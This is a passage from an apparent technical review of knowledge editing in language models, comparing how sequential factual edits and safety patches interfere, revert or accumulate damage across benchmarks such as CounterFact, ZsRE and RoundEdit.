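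Facts sometimes change back. In the benchmark that Liu, Cao and Li (2026) built for *RAG or Learning?*, Elon Musk regains the title of world's richest person twice between January 2024 and September 2025. Developers may also want to withdraw an edit that turned out to be wrong. If they have no saved copy of the earlier model and no record of the weight change, the obvious method is to edit the fact back.

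Li and colleagues tested this with a second benchmark, RoundEdit, which changes an answer to a wrong one and then restores it. They chose questions with several right answers to check for damage to the answers that neither edit targeted. James J. Lovelace, for instance, attended five institutions. The first edit replaces one of them, the United States Army Command and General Staff College, with the Cranbrook Educational Community, and the second puts it back. The edited answer is close in meaning to the other right answers in the easy half of the benchmark but not in the hard half.

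On GPT-J, ROME's edits succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time, so the edited question returned to its old answer, but the rest of the model's knowledge about the subject did not return to its old state. Among the other correct answers, 67 per cent in the easy half and 79 per cent in the hard half were less probable than in the original model. With fine-tuning, the figures were 96 and 97 per cent.

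This measure, the ignore rate, counts any fall in an answer's probability, however small. Harmless random drift would lower the probability of about half of the answers, so MEMIT's rate of 57 per cent in the easy half is weak evidence of damage, while fine-tuning's 96 per cent is strong evidence.

Li and colleagues propose multi-label editing, which writes three right answers together instead of one. With MEMIT on GPT-J, it cut the ignore rate from 57 to 2.5 per cent in the easy half and from 72 to 3.8 per cent in the hard half. But success fell from 99.5 to 94.0 per cent in the easy half and from 99.7 to 80.3 per cent in the hard half. The method also requires the developer to know the other right answers.

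Even then, the remedy does not restore the original model. An ignore rate of 2.5 per cent means that almost all the other right answers ended up at least as probable as they were before any editing, as one would expect after writing several of them in. The remedy also reduced how far the relative probabilities of the right answers moved from their original values, by about two-thirds in the easy half and by four-fifths in the hard half.

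Undoing some edits can also disturb others. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests ways to reverse some of a model's edits and keep the rest when the developer has neither the original weights nor an edit history. In GPT-2 XL edited with ROME, a re-editing baseline left the model's output unchanged for 85 per cent of the edits that were meant to stay. The paper's own method, which learns which entries of the matrix's dominant singular components to shrink, left 74 per cent unchanged, and deleting those components altogether left 21 per cent. Re-editing was the least disruptive of the three on this measure, but it still changed the output for about one in seven of the edits that were meant to stay.

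### Two facts about one subject

Two edits can interfere even when they don't contradict each other. Duan and colleagues tested this by editing different facts about the same subject, such as James's team and citizenship. Standard benchmarks hardly cover this case. CounterFact averages 1.1 records per subject, while S²RKE, built for this test, averages 4.9 across 4,503 subjects.

The first experiment used MEMIT to edit GPT-J, keeping the total number of edits fixed and giving each subject one, two or three. The more edits each subject received, the fewer succeeded. Scores on neighbouring facts and on general text prediction didn't change, so an ordinary check for side effects would have missed the problem.

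A wider comparison tested six methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B. ROME, MEMIT and PMET, a relative of MEMIT, all did substantially worse when every edit concerned the same subject. Fine-tuning, MEND and a method that edits individual neurons showed little difference, but this is a weak reason to prefer them because they generally edited less well to begin with.

To find out which edit caused the harm, Duan and colleagues scored the first edit in a sequence when the last edit had the same subject and when it had a different one. They repeated each test 30 times with different facts. The first edit scored much lower when the last one shared its subject. Both conditions included a later edit, so its presence alone cannot explain the lower score. This kind of control, which ConflictEdit lacks, makes the result good evidence of retroactive interference.

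They tested their explanation, that the keys are nearly identical, with just two MEMIT edits. When both edits had the same subject, their keys had a cosine similarity close to 1, so they pointed in almost the same direction, and the first edit succeeded significantly less often than when the subjects differed. However, the same-subject pairs all cluster near 1, so the experiment compares two groups that differ in more than their keys. Changing the key while keeping the subject would be a stricter test.

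The batch results give some further support to the explanation based on overlapping keys. Interference also appeared when MEMIT computed both edits jointly. Neither edit came later, so there was no earlier edit to overwrite, but overlapping keys would still be expected to cause interference.

In the paper's illustration, one edit changes James's team from the Lakers to the Warriors and another changes his citizenship from the USA to England. After both edits, the model correctly gives England as his citizenship but gives "Phoenix" as his team, which is neither the old answer nor the new one. A test that checked only whether the model still output "Lakers" would count this as a success.

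ROME therefore makes opposite mistakes in the two studies, probably for the same reason. Whether one edit affects another depends on whether they share a subject much more than on whether the facts are logically related. ROME fails to remove Marie's marriage to Jacques because the contradicting edit has a different subject, and it can damage the fact about James's team because the harmless edit has the same subject.

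Edits may also interfere with each other because their answers compete. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) suggests that some edits in a batch fail because an edit towards "Russian" also lowers the probability of "English", which another edit in the batch is meant to raise. This suggestion is based on reading individual cases by hand. A controlled experiment would pair edits with unrelated subjects but competing answers.

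### What remains of the original answer

Every pair of edits also involves the answer the model learned in its original training. If that answer is still in the weights, weakening an edit could bring it back.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, give the most direct evidence that it usually is. They searched for a single mask that would cancel many different edits by setting some of the edited layer's weights to zero. They trained the mask on 3,000 CounterFact edits and tested it on unseen edits in GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5. Before masking, the edited models preferred the original answer in at most 7.2 per cent of cases. Setting between 4.5 and 15.3 per cent of the layer's weights to zero raised this to between 68 and 82 per cent for the unseen edits. The masked model's top prediction matched the unedited model's in 60 to 78 per cent of cases.

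The same mask worked for facts not used to train it, so the original answers must have survived in the model rather than come from the mask. Holmov and colleagues argue that an edit writes an unusually strong signal, which later layers attend to so heavily that the original answer doesn't reach the output. When they applied the mask during editing, the success rate of edits dropped from 98 to 38 per cent. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) reports a compatible result, in which removing the largest singular components of the edited matrix moved the model's outputs back towards the original ones.

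Users don't apply such a mask, so it matters whether old answers return in ordinary use. Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured this with reworded questions in *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*. After one round of CounterFact updates, Qwen-3-4B still gave the outdated answer 8.6 per cent of the time with MEMIT and 9.8 per cent with a LoRA adapter. After they updated the model again on a different set of facts, old answers that had seemed gone came back in 12.7 per cent of cases with MEMIT and 17.1 per cent with LoRA. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 6.4 and 11.5 per cent.

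A short calculation in the paper shows when this cannot happen. Let *m* be the new answer's lead, the logarithm of its probability minus the logarithm of the old answer's. A later update changes the adapter's weights by Δ. The new answer stays ahead if

m > −∇m·Δ + (κ/2)‖Δ‖²

The first term on the right is the part of the lead that the update removes directly, where ∇*m* is the rate at which the lead changes with each weight. In the second term, κ limits how sharply that rate can change nearby. A developer cannot know Δ in advance, but can enlarge the lead and reduce the curvature.

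Nguyen and colleagues' method, CoRSA, trains the adapter to prefer the new answer to the old one and steers training towards flatter regions of the loss, where small weight changes have less effect. In Qwen-3-4B on CounterFact, it reduced outdated answers from 9.8 per cent with LoRA to 1.3 per cent, and cases of old answers returning from 17.1 to 7.7 per cent.

When an edit fails, the model may give a new answer instead of returning to its original one. In one case from *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?*, an edit had replaced "Paris" with "Philadelphia". After fine-tuning erased the edit, the model's answer was "London". Testers therefore need to record the model's answer as well as whether the edit survived.

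Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *CoME*, also try to remove the old fact while adding the new one, but within a locate-then-edit method. CoME computes one vector that would make the model give the new answer and another that would make it give the old one. It estimates their shared part, which should reflect general language ability, and leaves that alone. It then takes the rest of the old answer's vector, keeps only the largest 20 per cent of its entries, and subtracts a tenth of them from the value it is about to write.

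The gains from CoME were small. Over 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, adding CoME to MEMIT raised success on reworded questions from 88.6 to 91.1 per cent and lowered locality from 73.7 to 73.2 per cent. The combined score, which also counts success on the original questions, rose from 85.8 to 86.4. On Llama-3, adding CoME left the combined score at 78.2 with MEMIT and raised it from 81.1 to 82.3 with PMET. Removing more of the old answer helped the edits but harmed unrelated facts.

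These batch edits replaced what the model had learned in training, so they do not show whether CoME would help a later edit replace an earlier one.

### Repeated contradictions on newer models

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, ran a longer version of the edit-and-restore test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They edited the model's answers to 1,000 questions in three rounds, changing every answer each time. For example, the unedited model named Aubert as the discoverer of the asteroid 14 Irene. The first round changed the answer to the correct one, John Russell Hind, the second replaced Hind with Karl Ludwig Harding, and the third restored Hind.

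After each round, the model had to choose between competing answers instead of writing its own, which is a harder test for some editing methods. After the first round, a model edited with RLEdit, which uses reinforcement learning to guide its updates, gave the target in 72.5 per cent of free answers but chose it only 41.9 per cent of the time. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) found a similar gap when edited models had to judge whether a statement of the new fact was true or false. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model chose the current round's target. The unedited model chose the first round's target 33.7 per cent of the time.

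| Editor | Round 1: correct answer | Round 2: false answer | Round 3: correct answer again |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
| RLEdit | 41.9 | 8.4 | 27.8 |
| UltraEdit | 37.3 | 8.0 | 34.2 |

The drop in the second round is hard to interpret because a false answer may be harder to teach than a true one, and the paper gives no score for teaching it to an unedited model. Rounds 1 and 3 make a better comparison because their targets are identical. AlphaEdit scored 22.6 points lower in round 3 than in round 1, which in this report's terms means the earlier edits partly blocked the later ones.

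The contradiction may not be the only cause. By the third round the model had received 3,000 edits instead of 1,000, and Gu and colleagues found that models edited with AlphaEdit scored lower on general tests as edits accumulated. Using 1,000 unrelated facts in the second round would separate the two effects. General damage does not look like the full explanation either, because the model could evidently still read a passage and answer from it. When the prompt included a passage supporting the target, the model chose the target 96.0 per cent of the time after the third round, compared with 93.5 per cent after the first.

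AlphaEdit's record of earlier keys may have made the old values harder to replace. RLEdit doesn't use AlphaEdit's formula but also did worse, so the record can't be the only cause either.

Here too, many of AlphaEdit's second-round answers went back to what the model had said before any editing. Adding an irrelevant passage to the prompt reduced the rate at which the edited model chose the new target from 56.6 to 28.0 per cent. Gu and colleagues conclude that repeated edits leave permanent residues that make the model's memory less reversible. Their results show incomplete recovery after one attempt, but a three-round test can't establish that the residues are permanent.

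Nguyen and colleagues tested real chains of changes, such as the successive chief executives of Amazon. On Llama-3.1-8B, MEMIT added 89.3 per cent of the new facts, but its forgetting rate was 61.4 per cent on stored facts that the update was not meant to change. A LoRA adapter added 97.5 per cent with a forgetting rate of 55.3 per cent, and CoRSA added 98.0 per cent with a forgetting rate of 27.5 per cent. The updates usually added the new answers, and the damage was mostly to what earlier updates had stored.

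Among the 2023 findings that still hold is that editing an answer back does not reliably restore the earlier state, and newer work on leftover answers helps to explain why. The near-perfect override of the same fact needs more qualification, because Li and colleagues' 99.8 per cent came from isolated pairs and required only that the new answer be more probable than the old one. Replacement is much less dependable when a model has to choose between the answers after thousands of edits. Neither Gu and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues repeated the reverse or composite pairs, so those results still come only from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The mechanism behind them should apply to any editor that writes at the subject's key, but that is a prediction.

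Experiments with pairs of edits are useful for finding the direction and cause of interference, because an experimenter can change one property, such as the subject, and keep the rest the same, but they reveal little about how interference accumulates. In pairs, ROME's second edit almost always overrode the first, yet Yang and colleagues found that most of ROME's edits fail after 1,000 in a row. An effect too small to detect between two edits can still matter when it adds up over a thousand.

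## Benchmarks that apply hundreds or thousands of edits in a row

Researchers measure how small effects add up by applying a long stream of edits to one model and testing it at intervals or at the end. Most of the facts come from CounterFact, which consists of false statements, or from ZsRE, a set of questions whose true answers are easier to teach. The facts are mostly unrelated, so an ideal editing method would leave every edit working. These benchmarks therefore test whether edits coexist, but barely test whether a new fact overrides an old one.

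### Gradual forgetting, then collapse

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, January 2024) described the forgetting that later work has tried to prevent. The researchers edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one fact at a time and never edited the same subject twice. About every ten edits, they retested the earlier ones and ran four tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests.

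MEND lost nearly all its earlier edits almost immediately. Fine-tuning a single layer added each new fact successfully but kept only a handful of the old ones. With ROME and MEMIT, the share of lost edits rose slowly at first. Then a very large number were lost together, after 100 to 1,000 edits with ROME and about 1,400 with MEMIT on GPT-J. At that point, the ROME-edited models also failed the language tests, and new edits to them began to fail.

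Until the break, nearly every new ROME edit succeeded while scores on neighbouring subjects kept falling. A developer who checked only the latest edit would therefore have had no warning.

With ROME, a single edit triggered the break, and the same edit also disabled a fresh model when Gupta and colleagues applied it there. Such edits moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as ordinary ones. The edit that triggered MEMIT's break did not disable a fresh model, which suggests that MEMIT fails because damage accumulates, while ROME fails because of individual bad edits.

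### Ten thousand edits and more

Newer editors keep working through many more edits. Liu and colleagues used several methods to apply thousands of CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one at a time. SimIE adjusts another editor's updates to protect earlier edits, and HSE takes earlier keys into account when it computes a new value. The table shows percentages.

| Method | Success after 300 edits | Success after 6,000 | Locality after 300 | Locality after 6,000 |
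|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLEdit | 88.0 | 0.0 | 14.9 | 0.0 |
| PMET | 79.7 | 0.0 | 20.4 | 0.0 |
| SimIE | 98.8 | 0.0 | 20.1 | 0.0 |
| HSE | 99.3 | 64.6 | 20.9 | 4.1 |
| Batch-equivalent MEMIT | 99.3 | 96.4 | 21.0 | 21.5 |

After 300 edits, SimIE and HSE look as good as the batch-equivalent method. Only the longer run separates them.

Liu and colleagues give more detail for Qwen3-8B, which they edited with the batch-equivalent method up to 10,000 times.

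| Benchmark and number of edits | Success | Generality | Locality | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 |
| CounterFact, 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 72.5 |
| CounterFact, 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 |
| ZsRE, 1,000 | 94.8 | 89.1 | 38.2 | 73.5 |
| ZsRE, 10,000 | 90.9 | 84.5 | 37.2 | 70.5 |

The model did not collapse. Its MMLU score fell by two or three points, and its accuracy at judging whether a film review was positive fell from 83.0 to 81.5 per cent during the CounterFact run. But the success rate of the edits declined gradually. At 91.3 per cent, roughly 870 of the 10,000 edits no longer worked even with the original wording, and about half of the reworded prompts failed.

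In these runs, the editor treated each of the five edited layers independently, as the batch guarantee requires. Results were similar with the layers linked, as they normally are in MEMIT. Success on 10,000 sequential CounterFact edits was 93.8 per cent when the editor computed each new value on the edited model and 89.7 per cent when it used the original model. The joint edit reached 92.1 per cent.

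Zhang and colleagues tested REVIVE, their method for keeping updates away from a matrix's dominant directions, by making 10,000 edits to Llama-3 in 100 rounds of 100. By the end, MEMIT alone scored 62.3 per cent on CounterFact and 0.08 per cent on ZsRE. Adding REVIVE raised those scores to 95.6 and 83.5 per cent. On GLUE, the model's performance was almost zero after 3,000 edits with MEMIT and after 8,000 with AlphaEdit. Editors combined with REVIVE kept an average of 86 per cent of the model's performance after 10,000 edits.

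The 62.3 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because CounterFact's original scoring, which this test used, counts an edit as successful whenever the new answer is more probable than the old one. A model that ranks the two at random would score 50 per cent, so a collapsed model can appear to retain more than half of its edits. ZsRE scoring requires the model to produce the answer, and the same editor scored almost nothing on it.

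Zhang and colleagues then doubled the sequence to 20,000 CounterFact edits. REVIVE raised success by an average of 75.1 per cent over the unprotected editors. This gain is relative to the unprotected editors' poor results, so it shows that REVIVE still helps at that length but not how many of the 20,000 edits work.

The number of edits alone is a poor guide to how demanding a test is. Liu and colleagues' 10,000 edits required 10,000 separate updates, while Zhang and colleagues' 20,000 required only 200. In Liu and colleagues' test on ZsRE, RLEdit's success on Llama-3-8B-Instruct was zero after 6,000 single edits, but Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, measured 91.1 per cent for the same model and benchmark after 20,000 edits in batches of 100. The set-ups differ in other ways too, but a batch lets the editor reconcile 100 facts at once and gives RLEdit far more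 data per update. The single-edit results are more relevant to a developer who corrects facts one by one as errors come in.

### Whether these edits coexist

Qwen3-8B had a locality score of 11.3 per cent after the first 1,000 edits. The score counts an unrelated question as preserved only if the model's top answer is the one recorded in the benchmark. Unedited models often fail that test too, so the score doesn't show that the edits damaged almost nine in ten unrelated facts.

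SERAC leaves the original weights alone, and none of its edits worked in Liu and colleagues' test, so its locality should be close to that of an unedited model and gives a rough ceiling for other methods. SERAC's locality was 21.6 per cent on Llama-3 and 12.5 per cent on GPT-J. Batch-equivalent AlphaEdit scored only slightly lower after 10,000 edits, at 20.8 and 11.9 per cent. Liu and colleagues give no comparable SERAC figure for Qwen3-8B, so we can't tell how much locality that model lost in the first 1,000 edits. Between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, it lost more than a fifth of the locality it still had.

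A locality score close to the ceiling still leaves most of the model's knowledge untested. If the unedited model answers 21.6 per cent of the questions correctly, the other 78.4 per cent count as failures before and after editing, however the edits change the model's answers.

The older CounterFact score covers these questions better, because it compares the probabilities of a neighbouring subject's true answer and the false answer used in the edit. Unedited Llama-3 favoured the true answer 89.7 per cent of the time. After 10,000 edits by MEMIT with REVIVE, this fell to 62.2 per cent, although 95.6 per cent of the edits passed their own test. So the false answer overtook the true one for more than a quarter of the neighbouring facts.

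The edits in these runs mostly don't interfere with one another, at least when tested in their original wording. It is unclear whether the edits to Qwen3-8B damaged what the model knew before, but editing Llama-3 with MEMIT and REVIVE clearly damaged neighbouring facts. A better locality test would record the unedited model's answer to every question and check whether editing changes it.

### Early edits that help later ones

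Ma and colleagues found that earlier edits helped later ones for a group of editors that includes RLEdit and UltraEdit, contrary to what one might expect. The edits in the second half of a sequence worked better when applied after the first half than when applied on their own. In the main runs, the full sequence was 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 200 steps.

These editors share a step that Ma and colleagues call lifelong normalisation. For each new fact, the editor computes a gradient, a vector that shows how the layer's output should change to make the right answer more likely. It then subtracts the average of all the gradients so far and divides by their standard deviation. After each batch, it updates the average:

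m_new = m_old + (n/N)(b − m_old)

Here *b* is the new batch's average, *n* is the number of edits in the batch, and *N* is the total so far.

Each gradient contains a part common to all edits and a part specific to one fact. The editor subtracts an estimate of the common part, but early in a sequence this estimate is rough, so each update still contains some of the common part. These leftovers push the weights in the same direction and add up. With more edits the estimate improves, and updates for unrelated facts become nearly orthogonal. On GPT-J, the cosine similarity between consecutive updates stayed close to zero with normalisation and moved far from zero without it.

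Ma and colleagues prove this under certain conditions, including that the distribution of gradients changes less and less as editing continues. They prove that the updates stay bounded, which does not guarantee that condition. However, the drift they measured in the running estimates fell quickly.

The benefit of earlier edits appears to be modest. Ma and colleagues' editor, StableEdit, begins with 2,000 warm-up edits. On Mistral-7B, with real changes from Wikidata, success was 78.9 per cent with the warm-up and 77.0 per cent without it. The warm-up facts do not have to resemble the later ones. When the researchers used false medical facts for the warm-up, success on ZsRE was 87.6 per cent, against 87.4 per cent with the ordinary warm-up.

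Removing normalisation reduced success from 78.9 to 39.1 per cent, which Ma and colleagues call a dramatic collapse. But the unedited model also scored 39.1 per cent, and the other four measures were within 0.03 points of its scores, so the edits had not taken effect. This is probably because a step size chosen for normalised gradients is much too small for raw ones. If so, the comparison shows that normalisation makes the updates large enough, but not whether it prevents interference.

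Early edits may also help simply by teaching the model the benchmark's answer format, which would help with later edits even if interference between them stayed the same. In Llama-3, the score for unrelated knowledge on one benchmark rose from 27.2 per cent before editing to 69.1 per cent after 20,000 StableEdit edits. Preserving knowledge can't by itself explain a 42-point rise. On a set of claims to judge true or false, the unedited model scored 0.02 per cent, although guessing would get about half of them right, so it was evidently not answering in the expected format.

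Normalisation doesn't stop gradual decline either. StableEdit's success rate on Llama-3 was 81.2 per cent after about 17,000 edits based on Wikidata changes and 72.4 per cent after 500,000 edits from the same benchmark, though the larger run also used more questions.

### What an average hides

A success rate of 91 per cent after 10,000 edits could mean that every edit had the same chance of surviving, or that the first 900 were lost and the rest were intact. The second pattern would point to retroactive interference. If the losses were among the newest edits, proactive interference would be more likely.

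In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, methods that fine-tune the weights kept recent edits better than early ones, while WISE did badly on both. Gupta and colleagues' fine-tuning results show an extreme form of the same advantage for recent edits.

In May 2026, researchers studying multimodal models found that later edits kept reusing one small set of parameters, which could be the cause. Edits that share parameters are likely to overwrite one another, and the most recent edit has had the least time to be overwritten.

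The batch-equivalent editor should show no recency pattern, because its final weights don't depend on the order of the edits. Splitting Liu and colleagues' 10,000 edits by position in the sequence would test this directly. A strong recency pattern would mean that the implementation departs from the theory.

Losses over a few edits don't show how an editor will perform over thousands. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) found that each of five successive edits lowered the score by only about 0.5 to 1.5 points. If losses continued at that rate, a score of 100 would reach zero within 67 to 200 edits. In the study that tested the batch-equivalent editor, that editor lost 7.5 points over 9,000 edits, while some others fell from nearly 100 per cent to zero between 300 and 6,000 edits.

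### Storing edits outside the weights

An external memory avoids overwriting because each edit has its own entry. Edits instead conflict during lookup, when the system has to decide which entry, if any, applies to a question.

When the two presidential edits are stored in a memory, the Biden and Trump entries can both survive intact, but the same question matches both, so the answer depends on which one the system retrieves. The developer can remove this conflict by deleting the Biden entry. If the lookup then misses the Trump entry, the user gets whatever the model learned in its original training.

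Matching questions to entries involves another trade-off, because a strict rule misses rewordings and a loose one applies edits to questions they weren't meant for. Liu and colleagues' results on Llama-3 after 10,000 CounterFact edits show several versions of this problem. IKE, an in-context editor, places worked examples in the prompt. MEMOIR writes each edit into its own subset of additional weights.

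| Method | Success | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 100.0 | 13.8 | 21.6 |
| SERAC | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.6 |
| WISE | 97.2 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| MEMOIR | 78.1 | 40.2 | 21.5 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 51.2 | 21.1 |
| Batch-equivalent AlphaEdit | 92.5 | 71.4 | 20.8 |

GRACE recalled every edit when the prompt repeated the original wording, but about one in seven when it didn't. The stored entries were intact, so the failure was in lookup. WISE shows a similar gap, which could also explain its low scores on both early and late cultural edits. A question that never reaches the stored edit will fail no matter when the edit was made.

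On this test, the batch-equivalent editor did best with rewordings. IKE took 1.28 seconds per edit and used 46 gigabytes of memory, compared with 0.32 seconds and 36 gigabytes for the weight editor.

In a June 2026 comparison, a simple retrieval baseline beat every weight-editing method tested. The result probably depends on how well the model uses text in its prompt. IKE, which supplies edits in the prompt, had a success rate of 100 per cent on Llama-3 but 75.3 per cent on GPT-J and 61.0 per cent on GPT-2 XL, so experiments on older models are likely to underrate retrieval. For ordinary factual updates to a recent model, a weight editor should therefore have to outperform a retrieval system, which also makes wrong updates easy to withdraw.

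### How far the scoring flatters editors

Yang and colleagues object in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that the usual test supplies the correct answer word by word while the model is answering. This objection matters most for the results that involve long answers, because a single-token answer has no earlier part to supply.

Lenient scoring makes a damaged model look better than it is, so it doesn't undermine the findings of collapse, but it makes claims that edits survived less reliable. Zhang and colleagues' CounterFact results need particular care because they rely on the looser comparison of two probabilities. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't use the newer tests. Liu and colleagues require the target to be the model's top answer, which is stricter but still doesn't test what the model writes unaided.

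The results for lifelong normalisation are probably the most vulnerable to a change of test. Ma and colleagues score edits by matching tokens, which they accept may not fully capture whether an edit worked. In their tests on Llama-3, UltraEdit beat AlphaEdit on all four benchmarks after about 20,000 edits. When Gu and colleagues made the model choose between competing answers after 1,000 edits, AlphaEdit scored far higher than UltraEdit, which barely beat the unedited model. AlphaEdit's decline over longer sequences must explain some of the difference between these results, but it can't explain UltraEdit's low score after only 1,000 edits.

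Another weakness of ZsRE is that its reworded questions tend to stay close to the original, because they are made by translating it into another language and back. When Gupta and colleagues instead turned the question into a sentence for the model to complete, about 70 per cent of the edits that had succeeded as questions failed. One edit taught GPT-2 XL that Martha Neumark was born in 1904, but the model completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869. Liu and colleagues' 84.5 per cent generality on ZsRE may therefore be a poor guide to how the edits would fare in ordinary text.

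Questions that combine two edited facts are harder still. With StableEdit on Mistral-7B, 78.9 per cent of single edits succeeded, but the model answered only 37.2 per cent of two-step questions correctly, up from 29.9 per cent before editing. If the model recalled each fact independently and could always combine the facts it recalled, it would answer about 62 per cent correctly.

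## Experiments that apply safety patches and other changes one after another

The experiments so far changed facts, which can be checked against a right answer. A safety patch has to change how a model handles a whole class of requests, and it usually comes from a training run instead of a formula. Few studies apply several such patches to one model. The most direct test is by Arif and colleagues, who developed the learned prefix of 50 vectors and call it composable. In an appendix, they check this by giving one model three patches in a row.

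### Three safety patches on one model

Arif and colleagues patched Llama-2-7B for toxic language, then gender bias, then harmful requests. To measure toxicity, they had the model write 25 continuations for each of 120 opening phrases that tend to lead to toxic text. The toxic rate is the share of phrases that produced at least one toxic continuation. For bias, they used 144 prompts and calculated the share of generated sentences that contained a gendered word such as "he" or "her". For harmful requests, they counted safe responses to 77 prompts.

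The experiment tested three ways of combining the patches. The sequential method trains a single prefix of 50 vectors on each problem in turn. Stacking freezes each finished prefix, trains a new one for the next problem, and places all the prefixes before the prompt. Merging trains three prefixes separately and averages their vectors. The table gives percentages for each method and, for comparison, for each patch alone.

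| Model | Toxic rate | Sentences with gendered words | Safe responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | 100 | 66 | 10 |
| Toxicity patch only | 43 | 70 | Not tested |
| Bias patch only | 0 | 1 | Not tested |
| All three, sequential | 85 | 18 | 94 |
| All three, stacked | 93 | 22 | 100 |
| All three, averaged | 99 | 56 | 8 |

With sequential training and with stacking, the newest patch worked almost perfectly and much of the bias reduction survived, but most of the protection against toxic language disappeared. The toxicity patch's forgetting score was 42 points with sequential training and 50 with stacking. The newest patch partly overrode the toxicity patch, which is undesirable because a model can refuse harmful requests without becoming more toxic. Averaging the patches lost nearly all of their effects.

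The toxic rate somewhat overstates how much of the patch's improvement was lost. A model with a 7 per cent chance of producing a toxic continuation on each attempt would produce at least one toxic continuation over 25 attempts for about 84 per cent of the phrases. The average toxicity of the worst continuation, on a scale from 0 to 1, is less affected by the repeated attempts. It fell from 0.84 to 0.41 with the toxicity patch alone, and was 0.71 after sequential training and 0.78 after stacking. By this measure, sequential training kept about 30 per cent of the original improvement and stacking kept about 14 per cent.

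Arif and colleagues tested the bias patch both alone and after the toxicity patch, so their results can show whether the earlier patch blocked the later one. Gendered sentences fell to 1 per cent with the bias patch alone and 3 per cent when it followed the toxicity patch, so the earlier patch interfered very little. They never tested the refusal patch alone on Llama-2-7B, but on three other models a refusal patch alone cut unsafe responses from about 70 per cent to zero. The missing test matters less than it might, because there was little room for blocking when the stacked version refused every request and the sequential version failed to refuse only about five of the 77.

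The experiment applied the patches in only one order, which may have run from the hardest problem to the easiest, so it does not establish that the last patch holds up best because it came last. When Arif and colleagues trained single patches from random starting vectors, the model responded safely to 34 per cent of toxicity prompts, 84 per cent of bias prompts and 94 per cent of harmful requests (the last figure is for a different model, Mistral-7B). The toxicity patch may therefore have been the most fragile wherever it came in the sequence. Applying the three patches in reverse would show whether their order or the difficulty of the problems explains the result.

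The size of the loss is also uncertain because the starting point varies so much. The toxicity patch alone leaves Llama-2-7B with a toxic rate of 43 per cent in this comparison but 12.5 per cent in another table, also with 25 continuations per phrase. A third table, which appears to use five continuations, gives 18.3 per cent. Two random seeds gave 18.3 and 19.1 per cent, so random sampling probably doesn't explain the differences. If the starting point were 12.5 per cent, the forgetting score for sequential training would be more than 70 points.

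The bias figures have a different problem. Arif and colleagues also measure how unevenly the model divides probability between female and male pronouns. This number differs from the share of gendered sentences for the unpatched model and the single patches, and the gap is wide for the bias patch (0.49 against 0.01). The two numbers are identical to the last digit for every sequential or stacked patch. Those rows may show a single combined score twice, since the appendix lists one among its measures. A considerable part of the bias reduction clearly survived, but it is hard to say exactly how much.

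Arif and colleagues describe the averaged patch as worse than no patch on harmful requests, at 8 per cent against 10, but the sample had only 77 requests, so the difference is about two requests.

The paper also treats a rise in perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for another model to predict, as a sign of damage. Perplexity on harmful requests rose from 3.6 to more than 10. But in the paper's single-patch tests on Gemma2-9B, the safe reference model had a perplexity of 9.0 and the unsafe one 2.3, so the rise may just reflect that refusals are harder to predict. A knowledge test such as MMLU would have been a better check for collapse, but the paper reports one only for toxicity patches used alone.

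### What happened between the first patch and the last

A shorter test in the main part of the paper, using only the toxicity and bias patches, suggests when the toxicity protection was lost.

| Model | Toxic rate, per cent | Sentences with gendered words, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity patch only | 43 | 70 |
| Then bias, sequential with replay | 58 | 3 |
| Then bias, sequential without replay | 58 | 9 |
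| Then bias, stacked with replay | 83 | 15 |
| The two patches averaged | 100 | 60 |

With sequential training, the bias stage raised the toxic rate by 15 points and the refusal stage raised it by another 27. With stacking, the rate was already 83 per cent before the refusal patch, which added only ten points. The two tests are only roughly comparable because they used different amounts of replay and different numbers of bias responses.

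Arif and colleagues attribute the loss to aggressive refusal training, which they say overwrote the earlier patch. That is plausible for sequential training, where all three patches share the same 50 vectors. It does not explain the loss under stacking, where the toxicity patch fails even though its prefix is frozen and later training leaves it unchanged. The interference must therefore arise while the model is running. Attention mixes information from all the vectors placed before the user's text, so a new prefix can change the effect of an old one without altering it.

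This argument depends on what "stacked" means, which the paper describes in two ways. In the main text, each new prefix is trained on a model that already has the earlier ones. In the appendix, the set-up describes independent patches that are combined only when the model is in use, but the discussion of the results again mentions frozen earlier patches. If the patches were independent, their failure to work together would be less surprising, because none had been trained alongside another. The frozen vectors stay unchanged under either description.

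The bias patch did not simply replace the toxicity patch. Used alone, the bias patch reduced the toxic rate to zero, apparently because the model fell into bland, repetitive text. The paper's examples from another model, Vicuna-7B, show the same tendency. With a bias patch, it continued both "My friend likes gray color, and" and "My friend likes collecting, and" with a nearly identical passage about someone who "is very social and outgoing". Arif and colleagues rightly decline to count the zero as a real safety gain. Still, if the bias patch had simply replaced the toxicity patch, combining them should have moved the toxic rate towards zero. Instead, the rate rose to 58 per cent or more, which is worse than with either patch alone. Testing each patch separately would not have predicted this result.

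### Replay and averaging

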